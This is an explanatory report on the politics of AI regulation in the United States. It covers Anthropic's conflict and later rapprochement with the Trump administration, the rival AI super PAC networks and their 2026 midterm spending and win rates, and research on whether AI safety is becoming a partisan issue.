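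In April Anthropic gave officials a new reason to cooperate. On the 7th, after briefing several agencies, it announced a programme to use its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Ten days later Amodei held what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos. Her March injunction had by then lifted the government-wide ban, but nothing obliged the White House to discuss working together. Officials may have put aside their dislike of Anthropic because Mythos was so useful, so their behaviour in April is limited evidence of their motives in February.

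In June the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and later lifted the restrictions. The restrictions make the most sense if officials thought the models were powerful and worried about who else might get them, a concern they could have regardless of their view of Anthropic's politics.

The clause probably caused the dispute, and anger at Anthropic's public defiance, sharpened by its reputation as a liberal company, probably made the punishment much broader than the dispute required. A Republican-leaning company that refused the same clause might also have lost its contract, but it seems less likely that Trump would have banned it from every agency and called it "radical left". No such company refused the clause, so this judgement rests mainly on what the officials said and how far their measures exceeded any military need.

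Relations with the White House continued to improve in the autumn. On 29 September, four days after the government's victory in the D.C. Circuit and two days after Amodei's dinner with Trump, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump also signed it, seven months after vowing never to do business with Anthropic again. But in November his administration was still asking the court to keep Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

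## How has Anthropic responded, in words and in political spending?

Anthropic first responded to the accusations by stressing how much it agreed with the Trump administration. In 2026 it also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit whose political committees back candidates of both parties who want stricter AI rules. Technology investors and OpenAI's president funded a rival network, Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules and also backs candidates of both parties. Public First's support for Republicans as well as Democrats makes it hard to dismiss as an arm of the Democratic Party, although its largest known sums went to Democrats. The spending gave critics better evidence for a different complaint, that AI companies and their investors are paying to shape their own regulation.

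### Amodei's statement of October 2025

Amodei published his statement a week after Sacks's first post. Near the beginning, he agreed with Vice President Vance that people should get the most from helpful uses of AI, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimize the harmful ones. He closed with another of Vance's remarks, that AI would probably both help and hurt people. Both were milder than Vance's comments in February, when he mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Few people would dispute the comments Amodei chose, and they committed neither man to a policy, but they let Amodei present concern about AI's harms as something the administration shared.

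He then listed Anthropic's work with the government. The company had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, which he called by the administration's preferred name, the Department of War. It was offering Claude to federal agencies for $1, and government staff were using Claude on classified networks and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research. Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan. Amodei had attended an energy summit in Pennsylvania, where he had "a good conversation" with the president, and other executives had gone to White House events on healthcare and education.

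The list is a response to Sacks's complaint that Anthropic presented itself as a foe of the administration. Contracts are better evidence than attendance at events, because a company determined to obstruct the government would be unlikely to help it use AI on classified work. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to sell to the government, so the contracts do not show that it agreed with the administration's policies.

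Amodei wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics", meaning that people in both parties could support the same measures whatever they thought of each other. This is a reasonable promise about how Anthropic would behave, but it is less convincing as a description of the dispute, because whether Congress should overrule the states and how much risk justifies a new law are political questions on which people disagree in good faith.

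He named one disagreement with the administration, over the moratorium on state AI laws, and pointed out that senators of both parties had voted against the moratorium. He called it "a single proposed amendment", but it was part of the bill the House had passed, and a Senate amendment removed it.

Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about chip exports and surveillance. In his statement, Amodei wrote that the real danger to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips", and said he agreed about this with two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. The statement emphasised this agreement with Republicans, who were divided over chips, and did not mention that Amodei had criticised the administration's own handling of exports. It also left out the dispute over surveillance, though officials had complained about Anthropic's limits only a month earlier.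 The Pentagon broke with the company over similar limits the following February.

Amodei did not name Sacks, and introduced the accusations with phrases such as "some have suggested". This kept the argument impersonal and made it easier for Sacks to drop the matter. Amodei answered the charge about start-ups by citing California's revenue threshold, and the charge of political bias by citing two outside studies of chatbots. He did not mention effective altruism, Hoffman or any other donor, and his only answer to the accusation about Anthropic's ties was that the company hired from both parties. He also did not mention the fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, which had prompted Clark's essay and Anthropic's support for SB 53.

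Anthropic's best-known defenders, including Hoffman, spoke up before the statement appeared, and they defended the company's sincerity more than its record of cooperation with Trump. 404 Media thought that Amodei "grovels" to Trump in the passages about the Action Plan and the summit, and that he wrote them to calm investors. Its reporter found his points about SB 53 and political bias more substantial. The reporter also thought many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that frightening talk about AI benefits the companies selling it. But the reporter considered Sacks and Musk badly placed to complain, given their own influence over the president.

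The complaint about grovelling is fair as a judgement of tone, since a good conversation with Trump has no bearing on whether a California law harms start-ups. But Amodei did not give up any policy. He still supported SB 53, opposed the moratorium and wanted tighter controls on chips. Others thought Anthropic had courted the administration too little, and in June 2026 Fortune was still citing this as a cause of the company's troubles. If the statement was meant to end the hostility, it failed, because Trump was calling the company "radical left" four months later.

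### Advisers and presidential candidates

Amodei wrote that Anthropic chose staff for their "expertise, integrity, and competence" and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. He gave no names, though Fox News later identified several of the Republicans.

Anthropic has also continued to hire prominent people with Democratic ties. It chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked in Obama's White House and later sat on California's Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer. Companies that need access to whoever is in office normally hire from both parties, so these hires are weak evidence of Anthropic's beliefs.

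In October 2026 Anthropic advertised for someone to build a "presidential engagement" programme for the 2028 election. According to *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026), the new hire would identify likely candidates in both parties and teach them and their advisers about AI policy "on equal terms". The new hire's team would also run the company's political funding and help its leaders set political strategy.

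Outside experts doubted that the purpose was mainly educational. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which studies corporate political spending, told Forlini he had not seen a company formalise its dealings with presidential campaigns in this way. He thought Anthropic wanted to shape regulation or stave it off. The first motive fits Anthropic's record better, since the company has been asking for stricter federal rules. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy consultancy, thought Anthropic was trying to build relations with whoever is in the White House in 2029. Anthropic has put one manager in charge of both the lessons for candidates and its political spending, which makes it harder for outsiders to believe that the lessons are disinterested.

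### Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, founded Public First Action in November 2025. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may campaign on issues and does not have to name its donors. It works with three super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC can support either.

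On 12 February 2026, two weeks before Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. It listed policies they both wanted, including public disclosure by frontier developers, controls on chip exports, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both also opposed any federal law that overrode state laws without replacing them with stronger safeguards. The company wrote that "these policies aren't partisan" and said they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself and were not for its own benefit.

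News agencies described the gift as money for candidates. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that Anthropic would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates", and Bloomberg Government ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic had earmarked the money for other purposes but did not mention the restriction in its announcement. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

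The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because Anthropic's money makes election campaigns easier to run even though it does not pay for them. Anthropic's funding for advertisements about AI policy lets Public First Action use other donors' money for elections. American tax law also bars a 501(c)(4) from making election campaigns its main activity, which lawyers commonly take to mean that it must spend less than half of its money on them. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it may therefore spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on campaigns.

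Amodei's own donation had no such restriction. He gave $1 million to Public First PAC in May, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported, and five other Anthropic employees gave more than $2 million in total. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000.

The network was less open about its other donors. By the spring, Public First Action had sent its super PACs at least $5.5 million from people it would not name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Six people had by then given to the super PACs directly, which required disclosure. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and others with links to effective altruism or to AI safety circles around San Francisco. The largest individual gift, $500,000, came from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher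 at Berkeley, who said that using a non-profit to keep donors private "seems pretty standard". He is right that both sides do it, but Transformer found it ironic in a group that puts transparency first among its policy aims and wants companies to be open about their models.

### Leading the Future

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched the super PAC network Leading the Future in August 2025, two months before Sacks attacked Anthropic. The network wants light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million together. These gifts made up nearly all of the roughly $75 million the network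 had collected by mid-2026. It had announced commitments of $140 million.

Leading the Future also has one committee for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and a non-profit called Build American AI. The group took its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules and reward those who did not. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that Leading the Future's committees appealed to different voters in opposite ways. An advertisement in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while one in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

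Adam Kovacevich, who runs a left-of-centre technology trade group, thought investors created Leading the Future because Anthropic had been promoting AI laws. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that he doubted "any of this would have happened" otherwise. The timing partly supports him, since Anthropic had lobbied against the moratorium that spring and Public First did not yet exist. But investors would have had hundreds of other state AI bills to oppose even without Anthropic.

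Sacks also backs a political group, Innovation Council Action. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group planned to score lawmakers on how far they supported Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. Because the scores measure support for one president's programme, this standard is more openly political than Public First's or Leading the Future's, though a Democrat could in theory score well.

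### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a Democratic New York state assemblyman who was running for Congress in Manhattan. He had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future began attacking him soon after he entered the race. "I appreciate that they're being so direct," Bores told Semafor (*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

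| Date in 2026 | Spent by Leading the Future against Bores | Spent by pro-regulation groups for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| March | $1.95 million | $602,000 |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.5 million |
| Whole race | about $8 million | about $19 million |

The February figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), the March figures from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, the June figures from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and the totals from Rogelberg. By these figures, Bores's supporters spent more than two-thirds of their money in roughly the last three weeks. Each network had a March poll that favoured its own side, with Public First's putting Bores first at 20 per cent and Leading the Future's giving him 11 per cent.

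Bores lost his race for Congress on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI law, with Bores and supported much the same AI policies. He also had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but the winner was also a sponsor of the law. Public First had backed Bores, its best-known candidate. Observers had expected Lasher to win anyway, so the result does not show what either side's money achieved.

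The reported cost of the race ranges from $21 million to $27 million because reporters counted different groups. Rogelberg's $27 million includes spending by every group that supported AI regulation, and $19 million of it was for Bores. Stan counts about $15 million from Public First alone, so the other $4 million or so came from its allies. These included You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funds, and Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

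Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the two networks spent a total of $21.3 million, based on federal election records. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million of that, Public First spent about $13 million, $2 million less than in Stan's account. The difference may be money that Public First passed to other groups or spent on work it did not have to report as campaign advertising.

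Headlines about Anthropic fighting OpenAI also simplified the race. OpenAI's president funded Leading the Future, but the company did not, and Anthropic's corporate gift was not supposed to be spent on elections. Still, Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, told Michigan Public that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

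Kovacevich thought the networks were mainly trying to send a message to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to warn them that it would target anyone who pushed for AI laws without consulting the industry, and Public First wanted to show that it would help those people. A spokesperson for Public First's Democratic arm similarly told The New Republic, in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, that candidates who supported AI safeguards "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech".

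Leading the Future lost some support because of the attack on Bores. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again.

### The midterm results

Democrats won control of Congress in November. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped them in important races and that the super PACs against AI regulation struggled to turn their spending into victories. The table shows Bloomberg's count of both networks' results, as published by NDTV Profit. Public First supplied its own spending figure.

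| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | over $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 | 41 |
| Share who won | 59% | 85% |

Two of Leading the Future's races were undecided when Bloomberg counted. One was in Mississippi, where the network had backed Republican Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith. Fortune later reported that the state had elected its first Democratic senator in 44 years, which means Hyde-Smith lost. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, far more than either network.

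Other counts are much lower. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics by the head of the Higher Ground Institute, uses figures from Transformer's tracker. By 6 November, the tracker had recorded $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from the groups that favour regulation. The $44.4 million includes money from groups outside Public First, such as Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against candidates backed by the AI industry.

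The tracker counts independent expenditures, which are payments for advertising and other work that openly supports or opposes a named candidate without the candidate's involvement. These are easy to check because groups must report them to the Federal Election Commission. The tracker leaves out a network's other expenses, such as staff, polls and issue advertisements, as well as spending on state elections. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that AI super PACs were active in state races from California to Alabama.

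A network can also give money to another group, which buys advertisements in its own name. Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. The fund spent $1 million supporting Manny Rutinel in a Democratic primary in Colorado and $1 million opposing his rival. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* explained that voters could not have known where the money came from, because the fund did not have to disclose the gift until after the vote. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

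According to its accounts, Leading the Future had collected about $75 million by the middle of the year and had just over $20 million left after the election. If it raised little in between, it spent about $55 million, close to Bloomberg's figure and nearly double the tracker's. Even counts of campaign spending differ, since TechCrunch put the network's spending on primaries alone at $27.38 million. Nobody outside Public First has confirmed its figure of $63 million.

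### Why the win rates mislead

A network can achieve a high win rate by backing people who would have won anyway. The number of wins it should expect if its money changes nothing is the sum of its candidates' chances:

expected wins = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Suppose one network backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 per cent chance. It should expect 39.2 + 4 = 43.2 wins, or 90 per cent. A second network that backs five candidates with a 98 per cent chance and 12 with a 50 per cent chance should expect 4.9 + 6 = 10.9 wins, or 64 per cent. These chances are invented, but they show that a gap almost as wide as the real one can arise without either network changing a single vote.

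Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. Stan cites a WIRED report that it spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it on those seats. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general election races and lost all of them. The most expensive was for the Senate in South Carolina, where it and a linked committee spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

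In the summer, an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported that Public First's candidates had won ten of 11 primaries, losing only Bores's. Leading the Future had won 25 of 28, with two still to come. By November, Public First's win rate had fallen from 91 to 59 per cent, partly because Republicans it had helped in the spring were running in a very good year for Democrats, who took more than 40 House seats from Republicans.

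Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. McAdams, one of the main recipients of Leading the Future's money, called for "federal guardrails" after his victory, and Donalds supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. The money may still make politicians more willing to listen to the donors. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the network can succeed by persuading a minority to block a bill, while Public First has to help build a large majority.

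### Did the money help one party?

Public First backed nearly equal numbers of candidates from the two parties. Bloomberg and Gage between them name 12 people it backed for Congress, six from each party.

| Party | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Bob Brooks, Valerie Foushee, Brian Poindexter, Manny Rutinel, Scott Wiener | Won |
| Democratic | Alex Bores | Lost in the primary |
| Republican | Pete Ricketts | Won |
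| Republican | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Alex Mealer, Scott Singer | Lost |
| Republican | Celeste Maloy | Not in Gage's list of results |

Public First also backed Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the vote against the moratorium, for governor of Tennessee. In Florida's 25th district, contrary to the usual view of the two networks' party leanings, Public First supported Singer, the Republican, and Leading the Future supported his Democratic opponent, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

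Public First looks much more Democratic when measured by money. It spent about $15 million on Bores, $3 million on Wiener, $2 million on Rutinel and $1.6 million on Foushee, all Democrats. The total, $21.6 million, is about a third of what the network says it spent. In the first quarter of 2026, its central super PAC passed $740,000 to the Democratic arm and $300,000 to the Republican one. In the second quarter, when Amodei gave his $1 million, it raised about $3.4 million and passed $3.3 million to the Democratic arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Most of Amodei's money therefore probably went to help Democrats.

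But at least $18.6 million of the $21.6 million went into primaries between Democrats. That money could affect which Democrat won the nomination, but it did little to help the party take seats from Republicans. Someone who mainly wanted a Democratic Congress would have saved it for close races in the autumn. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely withdrew at that stage. Public First's support for Republicans in primaries should be discounted in the same way, since it did little to help their party against Democrats.

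Bores's supporters also had a nonpartisan reason to prefer him. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised him for using up political capital on AI safety before the subject was popular. The post is evidence that effective altruists are active in Anthropic's political causes, as critics say, but not that they are working for Democrats as such, because every serious candidate in that primary was a Democrat.

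Leading the Future's donors and candidates also lean in different directions. Miller and colleagues put political giving in this election at $116 million for Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million for the Brockmans, with both sums going mainly to Republicans. But the three candidates who had received the most support from Leading the Future by June were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Critics who judge Public First's loyalties by its donors' politics would have to call Leading the Future a Republican group, despite the candidates it chose.

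Support for both parties is only weak evidence that a company has the public's interests in mind. An industry that wants allies whichever party wins will also fund both, as Fairshake did before either AI network existed. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic, OpenAI and the investors as one small group that has given more than $180 million to get the policies it prefers. This criticism is nonpartisan, and the spending supports it better than it supports the charge of partisanship. The two networks want different laws, but in both cases people with a large financial stake in AI are helping to choose the legislators who will write them.

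The clearest partisan donation is still the $900,000 that Anthropic gave in California just before the election, although the company might have wanted influence with the state's Democratic leaders. Its donations in the next two years will be hard to judge for the same reason. Democrats will control Congress from January, and a company that wants a federal AI law would have good reason to give to them even if it preferred neither party.

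## Has AI safety become a progressive cause?

AI safety has not become a progressive cause among voters, since polls find that large majorities in both parties favour safety rules. Politicians are further apart. Trump opposes binding rules and many Democrats ran against the AI industry in 2026, though several Republicans still lead the push for regulation in Congress. The November results are mostly about data centers, even though they make AI look like a Democratic issue, and someone who opposes a data center nearby may have no opinion about catastrophic risk.

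### How an issue becomes partisan

Partisan coding happens when people come to see a position as belonging to one party and judge it accordingly. Officials who keep telling Republicans that AI safety is a left-wing project could make the charge come true, because Republicans may turn against AI safety for that reason, whether or not the charge was accurate before.

The political scientist John Zaller set out an influential account of how this happens in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message changes a person's opinion only if the person receives it, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts it:

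P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

People who follow politics closely receive more political messages. They are also quicker to notice which party a message comes from, so they reject more messages from the other party. The invented figures below illustrate what might happen when Democrats campaign for an AI law and Republicans hear about it.

| How closely a Republican follows politics | Receives the message | Accepts it, once received | Changes opinion |
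|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Somewhat | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Very closely | 90% | 10% | 9% |

If Republican leaders campaign for the same law, the people who follow politics most closely change their views the most, because they both hear the message and accept it. Zaller therefore expected attentive people in both parties to agree when their leaders agree. When the leaders disagree, attentive people move apart first, and the rest follow slowly or not at all.

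Gabriel Lenz tested a related idea in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). Voters who agree with a candidate on an issue may have chosen the candidate because of that issue, or may have picked up the opinion from a candidate they already liked. A single poll cannot separate the two, so Lenz used surveys of the same people before and after an issue became prominent. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Few voters switched to the candidate who shared their view of the plan, and more adopted the view of the candidate they already preferred. Lenz found that voters' judgements of performance, especially on the economy, did affect their votes.

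If AI safety were becoming partisan in the same way, leaders of the two parties would take opposite sides on it, and Republicans who follow politics closely would be the first to lose interest in safety rules. Support for a given rule would depend on which party had proposed it, and each bill would have sponsors from only one party.

### The precedent of climate change

Climate change went through the same process. George H.W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and in 1992 the Senate approved the United Nations climate treaty without a recorded objection. Gallup has since repeatedly asked Americans whether the effects of global warming have already begun, and the table shows the approximate shares who said yes.

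| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | about half | about half | under 5 points |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2021 | 82% | 29% | 53 points |

The gap grew most between 2001 and 2010, when politicians were also dividing. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, still wanted to cap emissions. In 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to do that, and in 2010 Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary badly. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found that Democrats who said they understood the subject well were more worried than other Democrats. Among Republicans this relationship was weaker or reversed, much as Zaller's account predicts.

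Republican voters may have turned against climate policy because they learned from the news that Democrats wanted it, rather than simply copying Republican politicians. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) studied decades of news coverage and found that it carried more messages about climate from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican scepticism rose in response to the Democratic messages.

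In polls, AI safety resembles climate change in the 1990s, before early agreement on that issue broke down. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 does not guarantee lasting agreement, just as its approval of the climate treaty did not.

The comparison with climate politics has limits. Coal, oil and gas employ many people in Republican states, which gave Republican politicians a strong local reason to oppose climate rules. AI companies employ few people there, and their data centers often annoy people who live nearby. A Republican politician who opposes AI regulation is defending an industry that many Republican voters dislike.

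### What voters of each party want

In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Four in five Americans said yes, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, cited nearly identical figures after the November 2026 election. If those figures come from the Gallup survey, they measure Republican opinion before Trump and Sacks attacked Anthropic.

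The question is also easy to agree with. It combines safety with data security, which almost everyone wants, and leaves out who would write the rules and what they would cost. Someone who said yes might still oppose a federal agency with the power to block a model.

The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. At first, 45 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats. Republicans had not lost interest in the issue the way they did with climate change. The parties did differ on regulation, with more than half of Republicans trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively, against just over a third of Democrats, most likely because a Republican was president.

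NBC's midterm exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than it helps, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Even if all of the 56 per cent of voters who chose Democrats for the House held this view, nearly a quarter of the other voters must have held it too, and the real share is almost certainly higher.

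*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The researchers randomly varied whether the proposals put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so they could measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

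People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as the gap for either of the other features. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety. The preference did not vary with left-right ideology, but it was stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable. People who knew more about AI also supported regulation more. Under Zaller's account, the ideological split would be largest among well-informed people if leaders had already divided their followers.

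This is good evidence that people do not need to be left-wing to want safety rules, but it has two weaknesses as a test of whether Americans associate those rules with one party. Lundgren and Tallberg pooled the seven countries when they compared left and right, so the average could hide a division in one country. They also did not attach a party's name to any proposal.

A party's endorsement can strongly affect how people judge a policy. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged either a generous or a strict welfare policy. When they knew which party supported it, they followed their own party, and the policy's content made almost no difference. Leaf Van Boven and colleagues later found a milder effect with climate policies, which people supported more when their own party had proposed them. Researchers could test for the same effect in AI policy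 by telling some Republicans that a law like SB 53 was Gavin Newsom's proposal and others that it was Josh Hawley's. A large difference in support between the two groups would mean that Republican support for safety rules depends heavily on who proposes them.

### Republican politicians

Some Republicans have sought stricter AI rules than Anthropic has. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme and forbid them to release any system that had not complied. Anthropic was then asking only for disclosure, and did not propose a power to block models until nine months later. Hawley dislikes large technology companies, but he is one of the Senate's most conservative members, so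 it would be odd to call his bill progressive.

Other bills have sponsors from both parties. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote one to protect AI workers who report dangers, and his co-sponsors include Marsha Blackburn and several Democrats. Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin proposed letting people sue AI companies under product liability law, the approach Sacks favours. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, as NDTV Profit reported. 80,000 Hours names John Kennedy of Louisiana, Hawley and Blackburn as Republican senators who have led on the subject, and guesses that many more are quietly sympathetic.

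A politician risks little by sponsoring a bill that leaders never bring to a vote, so these examples are better evidence that Republicans can support AI rules than that they will vote for them against the president's wishes. Opposition to the moratorium is stronger evidence, because senators had to vote. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, also asked Congress to drop it. Their main argument was that states should decide for themselves, which a governor can believe without wanting to regulate AI.

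Some Republicans do want to regulate AI. In December 2025, Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, proposed protections for children who use chatbots and limits on data centers. His elected successor, Byron Donalds, also supports state rules. Texas, which has a Republican governor and legislature, passed an AI law in 2025. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who used to work at Google, wrote a bill requiring frontier AI developers to publish safety plans. The White House told Utah's senators in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Such opposition from a party leader can make an issue partisan, because Republicans must then choose between the policy and the president.

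Outside government, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank concerned with marriage and children, campaigned against the moratorium and has urged Republicans to regulate chatbots that children use. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Because the statement was about catastrophe as well as jobs and freedom, it is better evidence than child safety bills are that some populist conservatives share AI safety advocates' central worry.

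Trump is the main obstacle. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress. Later that month he signed the voluntary accord with Anthropic and five other companies, so he does not object to every form of oversight, but he has consistently resisted binding rules.

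His veto matters more than his influence on Republican voters. Democrats will have 56 senators in January and, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026), as many as 260 members of the House. The table shows how many Republicans an AI bill would need if every Democrat supported it.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
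| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30 |

Hawley, Kennedy and a few colleagues could help a bill reach the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would require 11 Republican senators to defy Trump openly, which few Republicans have been willing to do on any subject. Some Democrats would probably also vote no, since Leading the Future supported candidates in both parties. A bipartisan group in Congress favours AI rules, but it is probably too small to make strict rules law before 2029 without Trump's agreement.

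### What the exit polls can show

In NBC's exit poll, which asked about several issues, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. These voters chose Democrats over Republicans by 65 per cent to 33. Supporters of AI regulation have treated this as evidence that AI helped Democrats win.

Voters who said AI mattered were clearly more Democratic in November than those who said it did not. Democrats won the national House vote by 56 per cent to 42, NPR reported, a lead of 14 points. Among voters who cared about AI, they led by 32. If the exit poll matched the national result, the remaining 44 per cent of voters must have favoured Republicans by about 53 to 45.

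But the same figures could arise without AI changing a single vote. Among all voters, 36.4 per cent both cared about AI and voted Democratic (0.56 × 0.65), and 18.5 per cent cared about AI and voted Republican (0.56 × 0.33). Dividing by each party's share of the national vote gives:

Democratic voters who cared about AI = 36.4 / 56 = 65%

Republican voters who cared about AI = 18.5 / 42 = 44%

The poll would show a 65 to 33 split if loyal Democrats were simply more likely than loyal Republicans to tell a pollster that AI mattered. Democrats had reason to say so, because their candidates talked about AI constantly. Lenz's work suggests that voters may pick up a concern this way, from the party they already support. By the same calculation, more than two in five Republican voters called AI an important factor, so the concern is not confined to Democrats.

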